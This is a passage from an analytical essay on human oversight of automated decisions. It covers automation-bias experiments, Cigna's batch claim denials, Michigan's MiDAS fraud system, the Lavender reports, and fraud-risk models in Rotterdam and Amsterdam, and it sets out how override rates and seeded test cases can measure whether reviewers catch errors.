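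Skitka's group later found that two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone. Training that specifically described automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, a partial exception to the 2010 review's pessimism about training. This difference is plausible because people who have learned to distrust advice can check it when it appears, but they have nothing to check when an alert is missing.

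Doctors are also prone to errors of commission. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still gave the right grade only about 45% of the time, compared with about 82% when it was correct.

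Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found much less deference in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly or well, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who saw the algorithm's prediction were no more willing to follow it than those who saw the expert's. This is a narrower test than Skitka's, because the comparison could not show whether people followed both sources too readily.

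In the second of these experiments, with 904 participants, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The pattern disappeared when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over discriminatory fraud checks had made officials more alert to bias. The experiment could not test this explanation, and the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

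### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested human oversight of biased software more directly, and employees in it put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well as an employee or a borrower. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

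The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic model. Participants earned more if the person they chose had performed well. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

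Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the model, whichever one they had. But even when the model's overall grade favoured one applicant by two points, they chose that applicant about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Participants who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, participants favoured men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

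Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The European Commission's accounts of the study differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission research group, reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI system whether or not its developers had programmed it for fairness. Both statements fit the data, but someone who read only the later one might think that the professionals usually deferred to the AI.

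The warning about discrimination evidently did not make participants resist the generic model more than the fair one. But they earned money for choosing good performers and nothing for being fair, which gave them a reason to tolerate bias. Many real employers create the same incentive.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that people rejected correct advice from an AI system significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. This was true both in a general public sample of 1,592 people, 9% of whom followed incorrect advice, and among cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, 3.9% of whom did. The 9% is a share of the whole sample, so if only some participants received incorrect advice, the rate among them must have been higher. The experiment measured only errors of commission.

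People seem to defer to machines more when they doubt their own judgement. Flight gauges and mammograms are hard to read, whereas most people think they can choose a good employee. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, participants said they added value by judging an applicant's particular situation, and they doubted that AI could rate an interview.

### Checking what a language model writes

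Large language models, which generate text in response to a question, may be harder to oversee than a gauge or a score because they can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical sources. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

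The doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those who received some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 23 points. The doctors were free to ignore the chatbot, and their course had presumably covered its mistakes. The trial was small and used written cases, so the figures could easily change in a larger one, but the effect was in the same direction as in the mammogram results.

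### Green's case against oversight policies

Because of results like these, Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make algorithms safe. (A different Green criticised the NTSB's findings on the Uber crash.) Of the 41 policy documents he analysed, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were guidance and ten concerned two controversial American risk-scoring tools.

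The weakest policies restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Green objects that an agency can escape such a rule by adding a token human signature, so the rule may encourage nominal review. In most of the disputed systems in courts and child welfare, a person already makes the final decision, so the rule does not apply to them.

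Other policies require officials to keep their discretion, but Green cites evidence that officials use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

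The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight. None of them defines the term, but they generally call for a reviewer who has authority to disagree, understands the algorithm and weighs all the relevant information. Green argues that judges already have authority to disagree, and that people struggle to ignore the factors an algorithm highlights. In several studies, explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and in another, making a model more transparent made people less able to notice its errors. The EDPS checklist recommends giving reviewers plain-language reasons for each decision. Such reasons may help, but an organisation should test whether its reviewers catch more errors with them.

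Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS when sentencing. The tool predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court was worried about its errors and biases but relied on judges' freedom to override it. In Green's view, relying on overrides lets an agency adopt a flawed tool and then shifts the blame for its errors to frontline staff, who have little power over it. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs many overrides.

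A reviewer who corrects most of a system's errors can still increase the total number of errors if the system is already accurate. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors fixes 30 cases, but if the same reviewer also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 38 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58. If the software had got 200 cases wrong, the reviewer would have fixed 120 and added 32, reducing the total to 112. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than 6.25% of the time.

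### Replies to Green

The best counter-example comes from a tool that Green himself examined, a risk score that call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, and they overrode many of the errors. These were real cases, and the researchers had not told staff to look for mistakes.

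The call workers also had information that the score lacked, such as what the caller had said. This seems to be an important difference between successful and unsuccessful oversight. A reviewer who knows something the model doesn't has a chance of spotting an error, while one who sees the same data and is worse at interpreting it mostly adds noise.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. Adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better alone, but the combination tended to outperform both when people were better alone. In one experiment on classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews,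 people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

The hotel result supports Green's conclusion, but the bird result shows that it does not hold everywhere. The bird result also suggests that oversight may become harder to justify on accuracy alone as AI systems improve, because people will outperform them at fewer tasks.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. He concludes that organisations should use human overseers only in cases where they have proved effective.

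Green proposes something similar, which he calls "institutional oversight". An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Both proposals differ from existing law mainly in the burden of proof. Both would require evidence before anyone relies on an overseer, while most policies assume that the overseer will cope.

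Under Green's alternative, a written justification can become as perfunctory as a signature, and public review depends on people with the time and expertise to read the justification. A small local authority is also unlikely to run its own experiment. But outsiders can at least look for errors in a written justification before the system affects anyone.

### From the laboratory to the job

Experiments probably exaggerate the problem, partly because participants have little at stake. In the Joint Research Centre study, professionals earned between four and six euros on average. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias than others when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Students accountable for other things, such as response time, did not improve. This suggests that holding reviewers accountable mainly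 for speed probably does little to reduce the bias.

Real overseers may also have better training and more context than volunteers, as the results from West Point and Allegheny suggest. They may have heard about past failures, which is how Alon-Barkat and Busuioc explain the behaviour of the civil servants they studied.

Other differences lead laboratory experiments to overstate how well people catch errors at work. Experimenters need errors to study, so they include many. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target, such as a tool, among other objects on a screen. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. An official who sees one serious error in several hundred files may therefore do much worse than a volunteer who sees one in four. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that many such misses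 disappear when people can correct a hasty answer, which many workplaces don't allow. Some of the effect therefore comes from pressing the usual key too quickly.

Sessions are also short. The 1993 flight participants became complacent within about 20 minutes, but few experiments follow anyone for months. Participants can disagree with the software without being reprimanded, so these experiments leave out the pressure on an official whose manager discourages overrides.

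A laboratory error rate is not a reliable estimate for a particular office. Accountability and context probably reduce automation bias at work, while rare errors, long shifts and pressure to agree make oversight worse. To find out how many errors its own reviewers catch, an organisation has to measure it.

### What helps overseers catch errors

Inserting test cases can both measure detection and improve it. Airport X-ray software adds fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Wolfe's group found that people missed fewer rare targets when they were given short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback. Both features seem to have been necessary. An agency that adds test cases to a reviewer's queue but never tells the reviewer the results will mostly measure detection rather than improve it.

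If test cases look different from real errors, reviewers will learn to spot the tests. In welfare or policing, staff must also be able to remove a test case before it leads to an investigation or a payment.

Reviewers also rely less on wrong advice if they have to think before seeing it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such designs with 199 participants, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with a simulated AI's help. One design asked participants for their own decision first, and another made them wait for the recommendation. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation. Participants liked these designs less, and those who generally enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

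Having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's recommendation takes more time, so managers may be tempted to drop this step once a queue builds up. It also does nothing about selective adherence, because a prejudiced reviewer's first judgement will be prejudiced too. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations check both the software's recommendations and reviewers' overrides for bias.

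Breaks and periods of manual work help people who monitor machines. Mackworth's volunteers avoided most of the decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes intermittently returning control to the operator as an empirically well-understood way to prevent complacency. Returning control works only when the operator can safely do the task by hand. It suits a pilot, who can fly manually for ten minutes, but not someone overseeing software that screens a million transactions a night.

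Feedback also helped Mackworth's volunteers, whose detection held up when he told them after each double jump whether they had caught it. Most reviewers never get this feedback. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they did not learn how well they or the AI had performed, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. A bank can find out whether a borrower repaid, but to find out whether its reviewers were wrongly rejecting people, it would have to lend to some of the applicants they rejected.

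## Reviews done in seconds

Reviewers who know about automation bias still need time to open the file, and an organisation can work out in advance whether they will have it. If software flags 10,000 files a day and a proper check takes two minutes, the checks take 20,000 minutes a day. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on files provides 360 minutes, so the organisation needs 56 reviewers. With only five, each file gets about 11 seconds, enough to read about 43 words at 240 words a minute.

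If the five reviewers spent two minutes on each file, they would finish 900 and leave 9,100 in the queue, and the next morning 19,100 would be waiting. Their managers could hire more people, flag fewer files, or have the five check 900 files chosen at random and admit that nobody checked the rest. Signing all 10,000 is easier than any of these and preserves a record that a person reviewed every file. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who has to approve an AI agent's actions one by one.

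### How Cigna's doctors denied claims

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, met this requirement for some routine tests and treatments. Cigna's procedure, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), starts after the patient has had the test or treatment and the physician has sent a bill.

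The bill lists one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of those for which it considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

Accounts differ on what the medical director does next. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Two said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna said that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could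 approve the denial if they agreed. This list does not include the patient's medical record.

ProPublica obtained internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, and would have taken 10,000 hours at two minutes a claim. One director rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, nearly 3,000 every working day.

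The 1.2-second average is consistent with careful work on a few files, since the doctors could have spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the others. Even on that most generous reading, 99% of the denials would have gone unread.

Cigna designed the procedure this way partly to save money. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and then reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often less expensive to pay for cheap treatments. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Individual review would have cost more than that, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on each claim.

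A mismatch between codes can be a good reason to refuse payment, and Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. But a test can be necessary even when the codes don't match. Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

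### Cigna's reply and the court case

Cigna disputes much of this. In a July rebuttal, Cigna (2023) stressed that the review could not deny anyone care, because the patient had already been treated. In a longer version on its website, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost services and that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. It adds that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that providers in its network should not bill the patient for a denied service.

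The 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's findings. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software checked about five million claims in those two months and doctors handled only a small share. But the 94% measures how often the software approves payment, not how carefully doctors read the claims it didn't approve.

Cigna members sued in California in July 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors did so by using the PxDx algorithm. The judge found that the policy could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent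 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage the court had to assume that most of the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the order interprets the promise but does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The evidence the court did consider favoured Cigna. A Cigna medical officer swore that the insurance claims of three of the six named plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. The plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict her, and the judge dismissed those three from the legal claims about the procedure. He also dismissed the legal claims for the unpaid benefits themselves.

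Cigna (2025) admitted in its answer to the complaint that it used PxDx to determine medical necessity, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". Software that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a simple one that learns nothing from data. Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the joint report, but did not give its own figure.

The evidence that could settle this is still coming in. In August 2026 a fourth named plaintiff left the case, leaving two of the original six, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, reports that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. A trial, if there is one, is unlikely before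 late 2027. A similar class action against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

### What state law requires of the doctor

The California statute in the case allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An amendment in force since January 2025 bars an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" from making that decision. The professional must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances, as applicable. Because the amendment covers any software tool, an insurer would gain little by arguing that its program is too simple to be an algorithm.

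Other states have followed. Texas passed a law in 2025 that forbids automated systems to make such refusals, wholly or partly. In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must individually review each refusal based on medical necessity and exercise independent judgement. Arizona's wording addresses batch signing most directly. But none of these laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, so a regulator who suspects that reviews are a formality would still have to ask for the insurer's logs. State insurance rules also generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

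### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

Cigna had a doctor sign off, but between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS accuse people of fraud, often with no employee involved.

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) uses court documents and interviews with lawyers to reconstruct how MiDAS charged people with fraud. MiDAS searched the records of employers and claimants and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website, where people who no longer claimed benefits might have no reason to look. Claimants had ten days to answer. MiDAS then sent a letter charging them with fraud, and after a 30-day appeal period it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. As safeguards, the questionnaire and the appeal both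 relied on the accused person noticing a message in time.

The Detroit Free Press obtained records that point to another problem, a serious fault in importing data that often left MiDAS without all the information it needed when it accused people (*Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, Government Technology). An employee who opened one of those people's files might have noticed what was missing.

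The state later reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent, an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The computer had decided these cases alone. Staff had done some work on about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed roughly half of those and reversed about 44%, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency's own announcement the same day, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), put reversals at 47.5% of the cases reviewed that year.

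The comparison is informative because the difference is very large and the agency, software, type of benefit and period were the same for both groups. But nobody assigned cases to the groups at random, so staff may have worked mainly on cases with stronger evidence. "Some staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a click, and the second figure was interim.

About 6.5% of the computer-only accusations were right, compared with 52.5% to 56% of those that involved staff. Human involvement probably explains only part of this difference, because the staff cases were probably stronger to begin with. If both groups had started with the same mix of true and false accusations, staff would have had to throw out roughly 94% of the false ones while keeping every true one, and few reviewers do that well. Even with staff involved, at least 44% of the accusations were wrong, which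 is a very poor result when the penalty could be four times the sum in dispute.

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000 and reports a $20 million settlement. Michigan stopped letting MiDAS issue fraud findings, and a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database says a new law required human verification. Such a law may not prevent a repeat if each verifier gets too many cases.

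### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published a report by Yuval Abraham on Lavender, an Israeli military system, based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers treated its output almost as if it were a human decision.

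One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and considered himself little more than a stamp of approval. According to the sources, the main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check could not catch a male civilian whose phone use or contacts resembled a militant's. The sources also said the military knew from a sample that about one in ten of the identifications was wrong. At that rate, some 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been mistakes, and 20-second reviews would have caught very few of them.

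The Israeli military denied this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the criteria in international law and the military's directives.

No outsider has been able to inspect the system, its logs or the records of individual strikes. The Guardian published the same officers' testimony at the same time, but its report is not a second source because Abraham had shared the testimony with the paper. Nobody has independently established how long checks usually took, how many officers worked as the sources described, what the true error rate was, or which deaths followed from such a check. The officers had direct knowledge, but a reader cannot assess their motives, and the military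 has an interest in denying the account. Timestamps would show how long the checks took, but the military holds any that exist.

### What an override rate can show

Organisations often know their override rate, but a low rate is not enough to show that oversight is working. It can mean that the system is seldom wrong or that nobody is really checking. The two hypothetical offices below each process 10,000 files, and both have an override rate of 0.9%. For simplicity, their reviewers never override a correct output.

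| | Good system, careful reviewers | Poor system, absent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,800 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 5% |
| Overrides | 90 | 90 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 1,710 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 200 | 180 | 10 |
| Errors found by re-reviewing 300 approved files | 0 or 1 | About 52 |

The last two rows show how the offices differ. If managers secretly insert 200 files they know to be wrong, the share that reviewers catch is an estimate of the reviewers' detection rate. Dividing the override rate by the detection rate then estimates how often the system is wrong. With an override rate of 0.9%, the estimate is 1% if reviewers catch 90% of errors and 18% if they catch 5%. This works only if the inserted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

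Re-reviewing a random sample of approved files avoids that problem, because the errors in the sample are real. At two minutes a file, 300 files take ten hours, which even the office with five reviewers could manage. Michigan's re-examination was a very large version of the same test, but the state did it after it had sent out the accusations.

Appeal results are a poor substitute for reviewing a random sample of denials. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), about 80% of the Cigna denials that customers appealed were overturned. ProPublica found that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If both figures applied to the same claims, then of every 100 denials, four would be overturned, one would be upheld and 95 would never be re-examined. The share of wrong denials could therefore be from 4% to 99%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to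 appeal, so 80% is probably too high for the rest, but nobody can say by how much.

Who re-reviews the sample also matters. Van Terheyden's first appeal went to another doctor at Cigna, who upheld the denial. An organisation whose own staff re-checked such files under the same rule would have recorded that denial as correct.

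## Caseworkers and fraud scores in Rotterdam and Sweden

Cigna's doctors had seconds for each claim, while a welfare investigator may spend days on one file. Even if the investigator judges the file correctly, the process can harm people, because a model's scores determine whose file the investigator opens.

Welfare agencies that use such models usually give each recipient or applicant a risk score and investigate the people with the highest scores. A caseworker, an official who handles individual benefit files, then decides what happens to each of them. When critics object to the scores, the agency usually responds that a caseworker makes the decision. In Socialdepartementet's *Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (2025), a written answer to Sweden's parliament, the minister for social insurance said that officials always check a flagged case manually before deciding it.

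Caseworkers review a file only after the model has selected it. They can clear an innocent person only by investigating them first, and they cannot find errors in files the model never selected.

### A perfect investigator and an uneven selection

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each have a 10% rate of irregularities. A model flags 2,000 people in group A and 500 in group B, and 20% of those flagged in each group have an irregularity. The investigators never make a mistake.

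| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an irregularity | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People the model flags | 2,000 | 500 |
| Irregularities the investigators find | 400 | 100 |
| Irregularities nobody finds | 600 | 900 |
| Blameless people under investigation | 1,600 | 400 |
| As a share of the group's 9,000 blameless people | 17.8% | 4.4% |

The investigators clear all 2,000 blameless people, so nobody wrongly loses a benefit. But a blameless member of group A was four times as likely as one in group B to be investigated, and the investigators could not change that, however careful they were.

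An auditor who read only the investigators' files would see nothing wrong, because flags are correct 20% of the time in both groups. Noticing the imbalance requires comparing the people flagged with the whole population, which is not part of handling individual files.

The agency can reasonably argue that its model is better than random selection, but that supports using some model, not this one in particular. Picking 2,500 people at random would have found only 250 irregularities and subjected 2,250 blameless people to investigation. The model finds twice as many irregularities and investigates fewer blameless people. However, a model that flagged 1,250 people in each group with the same accuracy would also find 500 irregularities, and it would spread the burden of investigation equally between the groups.

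### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam, which has about 30,000 welfare recipients, began scoring them in 2017 with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests to authorities in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over a working model. The reporters analysed it with the magazine WIRED. The city had refused to release the training data, but it sent a file of charts whose code contained the records without names.

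*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, lists 315 pieces of information about each person. They included age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's current or last relationship, and caseworkers' own opinions, including comments on physical appearance. About 20 concerned language.

The model passed these facts through 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions such as whether the person is a woman. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones, and the model combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and referred the top 10% for investigation. This came to about 1,000 people a year on average. A tenth of the city's 30,000 recipients would be 3,000, so the city evidently ranked only some of them or did not investigate everyone in the top 10%.

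The model used caseworkers' notes, which made the human check less independent of it. One official's opinion could raise a person's score, the score could start an investigation, and the city could then present another official's decision as a safeguard against the model. Missing notes could also raise a score. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and the missing comments slightly raised the score of a young migrant worker whose profile the reporters constructed.

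The score was a single number, so an investigator could not have told from it whether the suspicion came from a missed appointment, the person's age or an official's remark. Auditors found that citizens could not even tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a WIRED story that the Pulitzer Center republished.

In some investigations, the city only checked bank statements or proof of address. In others, investigators visited homes and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, presumably to work out how many people lived there. Small errors led the city to reduce or end people's benefits or demand large repayments.

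To test how much one characteristic mattered, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training records, gave everyone the same value within each copy, and compared the scores between copies. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch. It flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. When they changed several characteristics at once, the model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

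These ratios show how the model treated people but not how often it was wrong about each group, because the reporters did not have the results of the past investigations. The treatment was still a problem. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin.

The model was also only 50% better than picking people at random, according to Rotterdam's own evaluation. Random checks had found some irregularity in about 21% of recipients, so with a model 50% better, about 32% of the people selected would have had one. Of every 1,000 people investigated, about 685 would have done nothing wrong.

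### Where the training data came from

Rotterdam trained the model on 12,707 past investigations (copy of the WIRED story in PS News, 2023). About half of them had found an irregularity, more than twice the rate in the random checks. People under 27 made up nearly 7% of recipients, so a representative set would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. Yet age affected the scores far more than any other factor, and younger people scored higher on the basis of very few cases.

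The city also retrained the model every year on new results, including those of people the model had selected. In the example with the two groups, the agency has found 400 irregularities in group A and 100 in group B after the first round. If it treats everyone it did not investigate as blameless, its records show a rate of 4% in group A and 1% in group B, although the true rate is 10% in both. A model retrained on these records will again send most investigations to group A, and the results will seem to confirm its predictions.

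The gap can also grow, for example if the agency responds by moving a fifth of group B's investigations to group A each year and investigators still find an irregularity in 20% of cases.

| Round | Investigations in A | Investigations in B | Found in A | Found in B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 400 | 420 | 80 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 2,180 | 320 | 436 | 64 | 6.8 |

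After three rounds, group A appears nearly seven times as bad as group B, although nobody in either group has changed their behaviour.

An agency can avoid this loop by training only on people it has investigated, as Rotterdam did. The records in the example would then show 20% in each group, and belonging to group A would not predict fraud. But Rotterdam had selected the people in its records in different ways. Some came from random checks, some from the model, and others from anonymous tips or "theme" investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues give an example in which tips uncover more fraud than theme investigations and more often concern women. A model trained on the results would associate women with fraud even if men committed just as much.

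Random checks are the best remedy. If the agency in the example checked 1,000 randomly chosen people from each group, it would find about 100 irregularities in each, and the supposed difference between the groups would disappear. Rotterdam did run random checks but mixed the results with those from its other checks. Random checks inevitably burden more innocent people than a good model does, so agencies should keep them light, by reviewing some documents rather than visiting homes.

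### Why Rotterdam stopped

Rotterdam's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021. According to a question from members of the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the auditors found that the city was not doing enough to control risks to transparency, responsibility and fairness. Another question was about whether low literacy could stand in for ethnic background in the scores. The government later told the Tweede Kamer that the auditors also thought the city should keep better records of how it checked its variables.

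The trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten asked the city council to halt risk profiling. The city's executive accepted all the auditors' recommendations and suspended the model in mid-2021. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had changed the choice of variables four times and still could not remove the bias that its own assessments had found. The city now accepts that such a model can never be entirely free of bias.

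Rotterdam could have found the problem earlier. The model's code included a script to test whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top 10% of scores. The city confirmed that it had not used the script, which its handbook for data scientists did not mention.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority abandoned a risk model, and Amsterdam set out to avoid a repeat. The city's model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications. Until then, caseworkers had read the applications and passed doubtful ones to an investigator. In internal documents, the city said it wanted to avoid bias, outperform the caseworkers, and carry out fewer investigations, with more of them ending in rejection (Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud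 algorithm*).

Smart Check used only 15 variables, which did not include gender or ethnicity. Amsterdam chose a type of model that lets people see how each variable affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the applications it had selected, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The caseworkers' own selection was also biased, but differently. They were more likely to send women than men to an unnecessary investigation, and apparently less likely to send people of non-Dutch nationality to one.

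Amsterdam had to choose a measure of fairness. Of the applicants its first model flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch did not merit an investigation, so by this measure the model was harder on the Dutch. But among all applicants who did not merit an investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. When one group has more applications that merit investigation, closing one of these gaps generally widens the other.

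The city was most concerned about the harm of needless investigations, so it decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. It retrained the model on the same cases, giving more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and less to non-Western applicants who had. It did the opposite for applicants who had not merited investigation. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants.

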